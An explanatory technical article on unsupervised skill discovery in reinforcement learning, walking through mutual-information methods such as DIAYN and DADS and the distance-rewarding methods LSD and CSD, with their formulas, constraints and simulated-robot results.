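# Skill-learning objectives that reward distance travelled, and whether they amount to an unbounded drive

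## Learning skills without a reward, and why agents ended up standing still

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent, usually a simulated robot, practises a range of behaviours before anyone gives it a task. The hope is that a robot that can already walk in many directions will learn to fetch an object faster than one that starts from nothing. Since 2022, several methods have rewarded agents for getting as far as possible from where they started, in as many different directions as possible. The best known, LSD (2022), CSD (2023) and METRA (2023), measure distance in different ways, but all three respond to the same problem with earlier methods. Those methods rewarded agents for behaving in distinguishable ways, and many of the agents hardly moved.

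### The Ant

Much of this research uses a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant. *Ant*, a documentation page for the widely used Gymnasium software library, describes the robot as 75 cm tall with eight motorised hinges, two per leg. The *state* s is the robot's condition at one instant: the height and tilt of its torso, its joint angles, its velocities and the forces on its parts. By default, the library gives the agent 105 of these numbers and leaves out the torso's x and y coordinates, which will matter below. An *action* a is a set of eight torques, one per hinge, and the agent chooses a new action every 0.05 seconds. The *policy*, π(a|s), is the rule for choosing actions. In practice, it is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability distribution over actions.

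After every step the agent receives a number, the *reward*. In the Ant's standard task, the reward is mainly forward speed, plus one point if the torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high, minus penalties for large torques and hard contacts. An *episode* is one run from a starting state. It ends after 1,000 steps by default, or sooner if the torso leaves that height range. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Most algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where γ is a *discount factor* slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away counts about 13 percent as much as an immediate one.

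Without a reward for forward speed, nothing in its training encourages the Ant to travel. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives several practical reasons to train agents without a reward. When a task pays out only at the goal, an agent gets no signal until it reaches the goal by chance. Human feedback is expensive, while simulated practice is nearly free. People also find it hard to write reward functions that produce the behaviour they intend.

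The usual set-up gives the policy an extra input, a code z, so the policy becomes π(a|s,z). At the start of each episode, the training program draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), perhaps one of twenty labels or a point in the plane, and holds it until the episode ends. A *skill* is whatever this single network does under a given z. The codes have no meaning at first and the network can ignore them, so the training objective has to reward the agent for behaving differently under different codes.

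### Paying the agent for being identifiable

The answer that dominated the field from 2016 was to reward the agent when an observer could work out z from the states it visits. Mutual information makes this exact. Write H(Z) for the entropy of the skill code, which measures the observer's uncertainty before seeing anything, and H(Z|S) for the uncertainty that remains after seeing a state. Then

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s)] − E[log p(z)],

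where E denotes an average over skills and the states they visit. With N equally likely skills, H(Z) is log N. Since H(Z|S) cannot fall below zero, log N is also the most that I(S;Z) can reach, and it does so when every state gives its skill away.

The difficulty is p(z|s), the true probability that skill z was running given that the robot is in state s. It depends on everything the policy does under every code, and nobody can compute it directly. The standard remedy is a second network, the *skill discriminator* q(z|s), which takes in a state and outputs a probability for each skill. Putting q in place of p and keeping track of the error gives

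I(S;Z) = E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] + E[KL(p(z|s) ‖ q(z|s))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative. Dropping it can therefore only lower the right-hand side:

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

This is the variational lower bound. Training alternates between two steps. Supervised learning fits the discriminator q to recorded pairs of states and codes, which shrinks the dropped term and tightens the bound. Reinforcement learning then raises the bound, using log q(z|s) − log p(z) as the agent's reward at each step. With twenty skills, a discriminator at chance gives the right code a probability of 1/20, and the reward is zero. The reward rises to log 10, about 2.3, at a probability of one half, and to log 20, about 3.0, at certainty. The agent and discriminator cooperate, since both do better when the skills become easier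 to identify.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) applied the bound to the last state of each episode to estimate empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. VIC learned thirty skills in a small grid world where random pushes disturbed the agent, and the skills ended in different, compact patches of the grid.

DIAYN, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, shows the discriminator every state a skill visits and keeps p(z) uniform. VIC could also learn p(z), but on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, that version soon sampled only a handful of skills. DIAYN also adds a bonus for random actions, so its full objective is H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z), where A is the action. The bonus is meant to push skills further apart, since two skills that both act randomly will stray into the same states unless they stay well separated.

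Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019) reversed the calculation in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*. Their method, DADS, maximizes the information between the skill z and the next state s′, given the current state s, written as H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z). Instead of a discriminator, it trains a model q(s′|s,z) that predicts the next state. The agent gets the most reward for a transition that is likely under the current skill, according to the model, and unlikely under other skills drawn at random. A planner can then use the same model to string skills together. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, all three methods share the idea that a useful skill is one an observer can recognise by its effects, whether in final states, visited states or transitions.

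### Why ten metres earn no more than one centimetre

None of these formulas includes the distance travelled. Suppose an agent has two equally likely skills, one ending at x = −0.01 m and the other at x = +0.01 m, and suppose the discriminator reads x without error. The sign of x identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is zero and the mutual information is log 2, about 0.69. If the end points move to −10 m and +10 m, the sign of x still identifies the skill and the mutual information is still log 2, so the agent gets no extra reward for travelling a thousand times as far.

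In general, I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible function f, because s and f(s) can each be computed from the other and so carry the same information about z. Multiplying every coordinate by a thousand, for example, leaves the mutual information unchanged. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the main weakness of the approach.

Continuous skill codes have the same problem. The discriminator is commonly a normal distribution with unit variance around a learned guess μ(s), which makes the reward −½‖z − μ(s)‖² up to a constant. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), who introduced LSD in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that μ can simply map the Ant's joint angles to z. Even if the angles vary only slightly from skill to skill, the network can learn a steep function that magnifies the differences. The reward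 is highest when μ(s) equals z, and the Ant can reach that maximum by holding a slightly different pose for each code.

Eysenbach and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018. They wrote that "a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable" without making them meaningfully diverse, and they proposed the bonus for random action to fix this. The bonus works only to the extent that random actions spread out the states the agent visits. A robot braced in a stable pose can probably absorb a lot of random variation in its torques without moving much.

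Fixed noise in the observations changes the result. If the discriminator reads x through a sensor whose error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and training cannot reduce that error, skills ending at ±0.01 m yield about 0.005 of the possible 0.69. Skills ending at ±0.3 m yield more than 99 percent of it, and moving them out to ±10 m adds almost nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to separate its skills by a few standard deviations of the noise, but little reason to go further.

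A larger repertoire of skills needs more space. For a continuum of skills whose end points are normally distributed with standard deviation A, under sensor noise of standard deviation σ, the information is ½ log(1 + A²/σ²). This has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly with A. Widening the spread from 1 m to 10 m adds about 2.3 nats, and adding the same amount again requires a spread of 100 m.

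Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer*, deliberately used noise in this way, corrupting the predictor's input so that only larger differences would register. In their example, a walking robot may lift a foot 9 cm for one code and 10 cm for another. This hardly affects the gait, but a precise predictor can still tell the codes apart. They show a policy, trained without added noise, that seems to turn clockwise whatever code it receives. Someone still has to choose the noise level, which determines how large a difference must be to count.

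By default, Gymnasium's Ant simulator randomly shifts each starting position by up to 0.1, so it would be hard to tell two skills apart by a centimetre's difference in x. Joint angles distinguish skills more reliably, because the policy observes them and can correct them at every step.

### What the robots did

Insensitivity to distance matters because training often failed to find skills that make the agent travel. In the LSD paper, Park and colleagues trained DIAYN, DADS and several other methods on the Ant with two-dimensional skill codes and episodes of 200 steps, which is ten seconds of simulated time at the library's default step. Given the full state, DIAYN and DADS learned skills that put the Ant in different postures but left it in place. Increasing the number of skill dimensions to five did not make it walk.

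They also measured the average difference between the first and last states of an episode for each method, after rescaling every state variable by its typical spread under a random policy. On both the Ant and HalfCheetah, even after long training, the DIAYN and DADS agents ended up closer to their starting state than an agent with a random policy did.

The scale argument alone does not predict that agents will stand still, because an objective that ignores distance should not discourage travelling far either. Park and colleagues attribute the stillness to predictability. The discriminator has to infer the skill z from the state, which is easier when each skill always produces nearly the same states. Training suppresses the thrashing of an untrained robot because those leg and torso movements carry no information about z. Walking can also be made repeatable, but holding a pose is easier to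 learn.

Results from a hurdles course fit this account. HalfCheetah used skills it had learned beforehand and earned a point for each hurdle it cleared. With skills from DIAYN and DADS, its score fell the longer those skills had been trained to be identifiable.

A second explanation concerns how the objective is trained. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) analysed an agent with N skills and perfect estimates of every distribution involved. The agent can receive a reward of up to log N in a state it already knows, but receives zero in a state it has never visited. The reward is zero, for instance, when a discriminator has no data on a state and gives every skill the same probability, 1/N. The agent therefore gets more reward from refining its existing skills than from going somewhere new.

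In their maze experiment, most skills stayed in the room where the agent started. The methods they tested, simplified versions of VIC, DIAYN and DADS, reached no places that a policy with random weights didn't already reach. Gregor and colleagues had reported the same problem with VIC in 2016, explaining that the discriminator is likely to misidentify the skill in a new state and that the resulting low reward discourages the agent from going back.

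These two causes call for different remedies. Better exploration might overcome the low reward that new states give at first, but an agent that had explored everything would still receive the same reward, log 2, whether its two skills moved it one centimetre or ten metres.

How generally agents end up standing still is less certain than the LSD paper suggests. The paper presents a rival method, and its figures come from its own runs of the competing algorithms. In the original DIAYN experiments, the Ant jumped, and it walked along many kinds of curve but never in a straight line. HalfCheetah ran forwards and backwards and did flips. Those experiments used discrete skill labels, whereas the posing Ants had continuous codes, and the training settings also differed. Walking and posing satisfy the objective equally well, so the outcome depends on such details.

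Some support comes from outside the LSD group. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) found that robots travelled further when trained to reach the furthest goal they could than when trained with DIAYN. The paper concedes that a score based on distance suits a method that maximizes distance.

### Showing the discriminator less

Researchers could already work around the problem by hiding most of the state from the discriminator. Eysenbach and colleagues proposed replacing q(z|s) with q(z|f(s)), where f(s) might be the Ant's centre of mass. Differences in joint angles are then not rewarded in themselves, and the robot has to move its body for the discriminator to identify the skill. Sharma and colleagues called the version with only x and y coordinates the *x-y prior*. They applied it to both DADS and DIAYN in their Ant comparisons, and wrote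 that DIAYN needed it to produce competitive navigation skills.

Park and colleagues object in the LSD paper that someone must know in advance which variables matter, and that an agent judged only on x and y has no reason to learn anything except locomotion. The prior also leaves the scale problem unsolved, because it determines which variables must differ between skills but not by how much. Two skills that reliably end a short distance on either side of the start still earn their reward of log 2.

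When the reward was mutual information with N skills, it could not exceed log N, and the Ant could reach that maximum without leaving its spot. LSD and its successors instead reward the agent for how far it travels. This reward has no built-in maximum, which raises the question of whether anything else limits how far the agent tries to go.

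## LSD: rewarding straight-line distance in state space

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, or LSD, starts from the formula behind VIC, a 2016 method for identifying each skill from its final state. One part of the formula rewards the agent for moving in the direction its skill code specifies, and another penalizes it for moving too far. Park and colleagues dropped the penalty. That change alone would have let the agent earn unlimited reward while barely moving, so they added a constraint that ties the reward to the distance covered.

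### From VIC's formula to a reward for distance

With continuous codes and a normally distributed discriminator, the lower bound that Gregor and colleagues maximized becomes, up to a constant,

−½ E‖z − μ(s_0, s_T)‖²,

where μ(s_0, s_T) is the discriminator's guess at z from the starting state s_0 and the final state s_T.

Park and colleagues gave the guess a particular form, μ(s_0, s_T) = φ(s_T) − φ(s_0). Here φ is a neural network, the *representation*, which maps each state to a point in a latent space with as many dimensions as z, usually two. The guess is now an arrow from the starting state's point to the final state's point. Write Δφ for this arrow, the *latent displacement*. Multiplying out the square gives

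−½‖z − Δφ‖² = Δφᵀz − ½‖Δφ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The first term, Δφᵀz, is an inner product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. It measures how far the arrow Δφ reaches in the direction of z. The second term penalizes long arrows. The third averages to a constant because the distribution of codes is fixed.

If the code has length 1 and an arrow of length L points the same way, the first two terms of VIC's formula come to L − L²/2. This peaks at 0.5 when L = 1 and falls back to zero at L = 2, so latent distances beyond 1 lower the score. Without the squared term, the score is L, which keeps rising with distance.

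The remaining term can't be used alone, because φ is itself learned. Training could make φ(s_T) as large as it liked, whatever the final state was. LSD therefore solves a constrained problem:

maximize E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

This is a *1-Lipschitz constraint*. The right-hand side is the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between the two lists of numbers that describe the states. It follows that

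(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz ≤ ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)‖ ‖z‖ ≤ ‖s_T − s_0‖ ‖z‖.

Once the reward reaches this limit, the agent can raise it only by ending the episode further from where it started. The constraint rules out the steep functions that let the posing Ants earn their reward.

### The reward at each step

VIC pays the agent once, at the end of the episode, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of many actions earned the payment. Without the squared term, LSD's objective splits into a payment for every step:

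(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz = Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))ᵀz, summed from t = 0 to T − 1.

Every intermediate φ(s_t) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The agent can therefore receive (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz for each move from a state s to the next state s′. An agent that walks in a loop gains reward on the way out and loses the same amount on the way back.

The LSD paper's toy environment, PointEnv, makes the reward easy to calculate. The state is a point's x and y position, each action changes each coordinate by at most 1, and a training episode lasts 10 steps. Let φ(s) = s, which satisfies the constraint exactly, and let z = (1, 0). Moving right at full speed earns 1 per step, or 10 over the episode. Staying put earns 0, and moving left at full speed earns −10.

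Without the constraint, φ(s) could be 1000s. The same walk would then earn a reward of 10,000, and an agent that moved only 0.01 to the right over the whole episode would earn 10.

In this example, moving up and right at full speed also earns 10 under z = (1, 0), because the reward is an inner product and movement at right angles to the code doesn't change it. If z has two positive coordinates, the best response is full speed along both axes, even when one coordinate is much larger than the other. With this φ, nearly every code sends the point towards one of the four corners of the square it can reach. Park and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the shape of the reachable region affects which skills LSD learns.

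### Keeping the network within the constraint

Nobody can check the constraint for every pair of states, so LSD builds it into the network using spectral normalization. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced this technique to stabilize the training of image generators.

A simple neural network alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights W and applying a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never moves two inputs further apart. Multiplying by W can, but it increases their distance by at most a factor of σ(W), the largest singular value of W. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has σ(W) = 3.

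*Spectral normalization* divides each matrix by its own σ(W). The matrix in the example would then leave the first coordinate unchanged and shrink the second to a sixth. If no layer can stretch distances, the whole network can't either. To find σ(W) with little computation, Miyato and colleagues use power iteration, which in effect multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly until it lines up with the direction of greatest stretch.

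Spectral normalization limits the network's slope everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited, which is useful for a method that keeps pushing its agent into new states. An alternative is to penalize steep slopes at sampled inputs, but this has no direct effect elsewhere. However, because different layers may stretch most in different directions, spectral normalization can make φ shrink distances more than the constraint requires.

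Training alternates between two updates, as in DIAYN, but with φ in place of the discriminator. One update adjusts φ to increase the latent displacement along z. The other adjusts the policy to increase the same displacement, using soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that also encourages random action. In effect, φ comes to represent the differences between states that can be made large, and the policy learns to make them larger.

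### Why the skill codes must average to zero

LSD can also learn a fixed number of skills, N. With the obvious codes for two skills, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the agent can earn reward without learning two different behaviours. Suppose the Ant walks 10 m east whichever code it receives, and φ maps this walk to the latent displacement (10, 0). The agent then earns 10 under the first code and 0 under the second, an average of 5.

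This collapse isn't always the best available outcome, since an Ant that walked 10 m east for one code and 10 m west for the other could earn 10 under both. But training can easily lead to it, because once the Ant has learned one gait, the average reward can keep rising just from the Ant walking further east.

The loophole exists because the two codes average to (½, ½). If the agent does the same thing under every code, its average reward is the inner product of its latent displacement with the average code. Park and colleagues therefore chose codes that average to zero. With N skills, each skill's code has a 1 in its own position and −1/(N − 1) in the others. With two skills the codes are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the Ant that always walks east gets a reward of 10 half the time and −10 the other half. Each skill's reward is its own coordinate of the displacement minus the average of the others.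 Continuous codes don't need this correction, because LSD draws them from a normal distribution centred on zero.

In the LSD paper this was a practical fix. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) later gave it a theoretical basis by deriving LSD's objective, with some simplifications, from the Wasserstein dependency measure. This measure is related to mutual information but also takes into account how far apart the outcomes of different skills are. The derived reward uses z minus the average code where LSD uses z alone, so the two agree only if the average is zero.

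### What the robots learned

Park and colleagues tested LSD on the Ant, the HalfCheetah and the Humanoid, a simulated human figure that is harder to control. Episodes lasted 200 steps for the first two robots and 1,000 for the Humanoid. They ran each experiment eight times. Training the Ant took two million episodes, or about 230 days of simulated time at the library's default time step.

The Ant robot in these experiments had its x and y coordinates in its state, unlike Gymnasium's default Ant. Without them, crossing the floor would hardly change the distance between the first and last states, so LSD would give the robot little reward for walking.

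With two-dimensional continuous codes, the Ant walked far from its starting point in almost every direction, and the Humanoid walked or ran in many directions. To compare methods, the researchers sampled 200 trajectories per run, divided the floor into 1 × 1 cells and counted the cells the robot entered. On both robots, LSD covered more cells than any of six earlier methods, including DIAYN and DADS.

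Counting floor cells favours LSD, which ends up rewarding travel across the floor. The most informative comparisons are therefore with DIAYN and DADS under the x-y prior. LSD covered more ground than either while using the full state, which suggests that the distance reward had an effect beyond the choice of variables.

The code that Park and colleagues released for the Humanoid adds an "alive" bonus of 0.03 per step to the distance reward. They gave most of the competing methods the same bonus and reported that its size made little difference.

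On the Ant and the Humanoid, the learned φ depended mainly on the x and y coordinates, and on the Ant it had almost no correlation with the angles of the eight leg joints. A walking robot swings its legs back and forth, so its joint angles have little net change over an episode, while its position keeps changing in the same direction.

Discrete codes produced more variety. In a set of sixteen Ant skills, five moved the robot across the floor, six rotated it, two flipped it over and three held a pose. HalfCheetah, with eight skills, learned to run in both directions, roll and adopt different postures. Park and colleagues attribute this variety to the way the codes contrast each skill with the others. The three posing skills show that an agent rewarded for distance can still learn to stay still, at least when it has many codes to fill.

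They then froze the skills and trained a second network to choose among them for specific tasks. Longer training made LSD's skills more useful on the hurdles course, whereas it had made DIAYN's and DADS's less useful there. LSD also scored highest on tasks that required the Ant or the Humanoid to reach one goal or several in a row.

### Removing one part at a time

LSD differs from DIAYN in several ways at once, so Park and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a method to see which ones matter. They varied three things on the Ant, in every combination:

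- **How the reward compares φ with z.** The alternatives to LSD's inner product were DIAYN's squared distance and an inner product that first scales both vectors to length 1.
- **What φ is applied to.** LSD uses the change φ(s′) − φ(s). The alternatives used the current state, the next state or the raw difference s′ − s.
- **Whether φ has spectral normalization.**

Coverage dropped sharply when any of LSD's three choices was missing. The most informative variant is DIAYN with spectral normalization, which shows that the constraint alone doesn't make a robot travel. The constraint stops φ from magnifying tiny differences, but the reward is still highest when φ(s′) equals z, so the agent has a fixed target and loses reward by going past it. A two-dimensional z drawn from the standard normal distribution has an average length of about 1.25, so a typical skill needs a latent vector of only that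 length.

Scaling both vectors to length 1 has a similar effect because it discards the length of the displacement. The variants that reward φ(s′) rather than the change in φ covered much less ground in the experiment. The reason is less obvious, since distant states can still score higher, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### Choosing a skill by pointing at the goal

Because LSD aligns directions in latent space with skill codes, φ can also be used for navigation. To go from the current state s to a goal state g, the program computes

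z = α (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

and gives this code to the policy. The formula takes the latent arrow from s to g and rescales it to length α, which is set to the average length of the training codes, about 1.25 in two dimensions. The program recomputes z at every step, so it can correct the course as the robot moves. For the Ant, g is the robot's current state with the goal's x and y substituted in. This is *zero-shot* goal following, meaning that it needs no further training. When the Ant had to visit several goals in a row, it did better than the second network trained to choose LSD's skills.

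DIAYN can also follow goals, by using its discriminator to find the code that best matches the goal state. This ties each code to a place, whereas LSD ties it to a direction. Park and colleagues returned to PointEnv to compare the two methods without the complications of walking. They trained agents on 10-step episodes, then gave them 100 steps to reach a random goal inside a square centred on the origin. The numbers below are average rewards, where reaching a goal earns 1. DIAYN-XYO is a version of DIAYN whose policy doesn't receive the agent's position as input.

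| Largest goal coordinate | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN-XYO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

LSD's agents started training within 10 units of the origin on each axis and could move 10 more, so at least fifteen-sixteenths of the goals in the widest square lay outside the area they could reach in training. The direction rule still worked for those goals, but DIAYN's discriminator had to extrapolate, which led to codes unlike those used in training. With goals up to 40 units away on each axis, DIAYN's codes had an average length of about 3.84. A two-dimensional standard normal distribution produces a code at least that long roughly once in 1,600 draws.

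The gap between 0.92 and 0.05 somewhat overstates LSD's advantage. LSD and plain DIAYN both trained from random starting points, which seems to have hurt DIAYN. DIAYN-XYO trained from a fixed start and did better, so comparing 0.92 with 0.15 is fairer. The test is also weak evidence about learning to travel, since a point can move at full speed from the outset. It mainly shows that skills tied to directions generalize to distant goals better than skills tied to places.

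### What counts as far

The direction rule works partly because continuous LSD ignores the length of z. Doubling z doubles the distance reward for every behaviour without changing which behaviour earns the most. With either (0.5, 0) or (2, 0) as its code, the point therefore earns the most by going right as far as it can, rather than by stopping after three metres. Park and colleagues list as a limitation that continuous LSD mostly learns to move as far as possible. The Ant still learned mainly locomotion when given codes with three, four or five dimensions, and some different codes led in the same direction.

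LSD's advantage may also depend on having room to travel. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) tested it in small grid worlds, including one with four rooms and a tool to pick up in each. They measured how many different states an agent could reach by running its skills in sequence, and summed the results over sequences of different lengths. LSD scored 0.61 and DIAYN 0.62. A modified LSD, which gave each skill a single variable to change and penalized changes to anything else, scored 1.84. One such variable was whether the agent had picked up a particular tool.

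In another grid world, an agent collected resources and destroyed any plant it walked over. When the task reward didn't include the plants, agents using ordinary LSD skills destroyed them while collecting the reward, whereas agents using the modified skills left them intact. Destroying a plant slightly increases the straight-line distance that LSD rewards, because it adds one more difference between the first state and the last.

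Camera images cause a more basic problem. A 64 × 64 image with three colour values per pixel is a list of 12,288 numbers, and the straight-line distance between two such lists depends on how much the colours change, which can have little to do with how far the robot has moved. Once the view has changed completely, moving another ten metres may not increase the distance between the images. Park and colleagues anticipated this problem in the LSD paper, and the METRA experiments confirmed it. LSD found walking skills for the Ant and HalfCheetah from state variables, but failed on a four-legged robot and a humanoid when given only images, even though coloured floors showed the robots' positions.

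Even with state variables, distance depends on the choice of units. The Ant's state mixes metres, angles and speeds, and Euclidean distance adds up their squared differences as if they were comparable. Park and colleagues divided each variable by its standard deviation over 10,000 episodes of random action, so their distance measure depends on what an untrained robot happens to do. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for one variable and 1 for another, a one-unit change in the first counts as ten times as far as the same change in the second.

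In the LSD paper, a simulated robot arm called Fetch learned to push, slide and lift an object in many directions, but φ received only the object's state. When Park and colleagues removed that restriction for the CSD paper, LSD mostly learned to move the arm rather than the object. The gripper's coordinates counted as much as the object's and were much easier to change. The researchers tried rescaling each variable, first by its spread in randomly generated episodes and then by a running estimate of how much it changed per step, but LSD still did not learn to manipulate the object.

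## CSD: rewarding changes the agent finds hard to make

Given the full state in the Fetch tasks, LSD mostly learned to move the robot arm and left the object alone. Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD) keeps LSD's reward but measures distance so that a change counts as large if the agent rarely makes it. Pushing the object therefore counts for more than moving the arm, at least until the agent has learned to push.

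### A scheme that accepts any distance

In the CSD paper, Park and colleagues first generalized LSD to what they call *distance-maximizing skill discovery*, or DSD:

maximize E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y.

Here s′ is the state one step after s, and d can be any function that gives a non-negative number for each pair of states. Setting d(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ gives LSD. Later work also uses this description. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), for instance, presents LSD, CSD and METRA as one objective with three choices of d.

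Ordinary distances obey three rules. The distance from a state to itself is zero, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct route. A function that obeys these rules is a *pseudometric*. A distance learned by a neural network will usually break at least one of them. The constraint still makes sense in that case, because Park and colleagues proved that for any non-negative d, there is a pseudometric d̃, never larger than d, such that φ satisfies the constraint under d exactly when it does under d̃.

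The proof constructs the *induced pseudometric* d̃. The distance d̃(x, y) is the lowest total over all chains of states from x to y, where each step between two states counts as the smaller of d in the two directions. Suppose d is the same in both directions, with d(A, B) = 1, d(B, C) = 1 and d(A, C) = 10. The constraint keeps φ(A) and φ(C) each within 1 of φ(B), so they can be at most 2 apart, and the 10 has no effect.

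LSD's spectral normalization doesn't carry over to an arbitrary d, so Park and colleagues used a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*. Training adjusts φ to raise

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + λ min(ε, d(s, s′) − ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖)],

where ε is a tiny positive number, 10⁻⁶ in the experiments. If φ places two states further apart than d allows, the second term becomes negative and lowers the score. If φ places them closer together than it needs to, the term is at most λε, so spare room in one place can't make up for a violation elsewhere. A separate update raises λ while φ is breaking the constraint and lowers it once φ complies.

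The policy receives the same reward as in LSD. The distance d affects this reward only by limiting how far apart φ can place two states. The limit is looser than LSD's because CSD penalizes violations only on transitions from the agent's episodes.

### Measuring how unusual a change is

CSD's distance comes from another network, which predicts the agent's next state. Given a state s, this network outputs a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), which describes how widely the next states spread around the prediction. It learns from the transitions that the current skills produce. The distance is

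d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)).

For a given starting state, the formula's value increases as the model's probability for s′ falls. Park and colleagues use a separate variance for each state variable and ignore correlations between variables. The formula then divides each variable's squared prediction error by its variance and adds the results.

Suppose the model predicts no change on average. If the arm's position has a variance of 1, moving the arm by one unit in a single step contributes 1²/1 = 1 to the distance. If the object seldom moves and its position has a variance of 0.01, pushing it by one unit contributes 1²/0.01 = 100. φ can then place the states before and after the push 100 times as far apart as those before and after the arm movement, and the reward can be 100 times as large. As the agent learns to push, the object moves more often in its episodes and the fitted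 variance rises. The same push contributes 10 when the variance reaches 0.1, and 1, the same as moving the arm, when it reaches 1.

To keep training stable, Park and colleagues also divide the variances at each state by their geometric mean. The product of the variances is then always 1, so a variable's weight depends on how its variance compares with the others'. The table shows the effect for an agent that moves its arm routinely and then learns to move a kettle, but not a microwave door. The numbers are illustrative, and each "weight" is how much a one-unit move adds to the distance after the division.

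| | Variance before | Weight before | Variance after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Kettle | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Microwave door | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 21.5 |

The agent treats the door exactly as it did before, yet moving the door now counts nearly five times as much.

Dividing by the variance also removes LSD's dependence on units. Converting the object's position from metres to centimetres multiplies both its squared error and its variance by 10,000, so its importance relative to the other variables stays the same.

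An agent could produce many unusual transitions by flailing, but CSD gives little reward for this because the movement must also go in the direction z specifies. Park and colleagues compared CSD with an exploration method that rewards transitions for which several models make different predictions. On the Ant and HalfCheetah, that method led to chaotic movement, while CSD's agents kept going in consistent directions. CSD also scored higher on state coverage in most of the six test environments. Tying the reward to z should also filter out events that the agent can't influence. The codes average to zero, so a change that happens regardless of the code adds nothing to the average reward.

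### Detours and one-way changes

CSD's d can break all three rules for distances. If the model predicts that the agent will move, d(s, s) is greater than zero. The distance from x to y can differ from the distance from y to x, because μ and Σ depend on the starting state. Squaring the errors can also make a detour shorter than the direct route. The theorem implies that the limit on φ is the total of d along the easiest chain of states, even when d for the direct step is larger.

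Park and colleagues conclude that CSD should lead the agent to rare changes that it can't replace with a series of easy ones, and they consider this desirable. If the arm can lift a kettle with either one rare jerk or a series of routine movements, the routine movements limit the reward for lifting it either way.

Taking the smaller of the two directions also limits the reward for a hard change that is easy to reverse. Suppose that knocking a cup over counts 1 and setting it upright counts 100. The distance between φ(upright) and φ(fallen) is the same both ways, so it can be at most 1. Learning to set the cup upright then earns no more than learning to knock it over. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a problem where many changes are irreversible, and suggest applying the constraint only in the direction that matters.

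The theorem also assumes that the constraint covers every pair of states, and its chains can include physically impossible steps. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a version closer to what happens in training. This version constrains only consecutive states and considers only chains that an agent could follow. But the proof assumes that d is the same in both directions, so it doesn't cover the cup.

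The difference between theory and training matters because CSD squares the errors. With a variance of 1 and a prediction of no change, one step of length 1 counts as 1, but ten steps of length 0.1 count as 0.01 each, or 0.1 in total. The total approaches zero as the same distance is split into smaller steps, so a φ that obeyed the constraint for every pair of states would have to map them all to the same point, and the agent would get no reward. CSD probably avoids this collapse because it applies the constraint only to steps the agent takes, which are rarely so small. *SUSD* (Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) takes the square root of the distance instead, so ten steps of 0.1 add up to 1 again.

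### Moving the object

Park and colleagues tested CSD on three Fetch tasks: pushing an object, sliding it across a slippery table, and picking it up with a two-fingered gripper. Each method trained for 80,000 episodes of 50 steps and received the full state. The team repeated every experiment eight times. CSD learned to move the object in many directions in all three tasks, while LSD, DIAYN and DADS mainly varied the position of the arm.

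CSD's skills were also more useful for moving the object to a chosen goal when a second network learned to select among them. Soft actor-critic, the underlying learning algorithm, did much worse without skills. With four times as much training, it solved the sliding task but neither of the others.

The researchers then restricted φ or the discriminator to the object's coordinates in the earlier methods, as those methods had needed before. Unrestricted CSD mostly matched the best of them. With the same restriction, CSD learned to pick up the object in all eight runs, while LSD did so in three and mostly threw the object away in the others. The arm's movements no longer counted in either method, so the gap probably reflects the extra weight CSD gives to lifting, which is harder than knocking the object aside.

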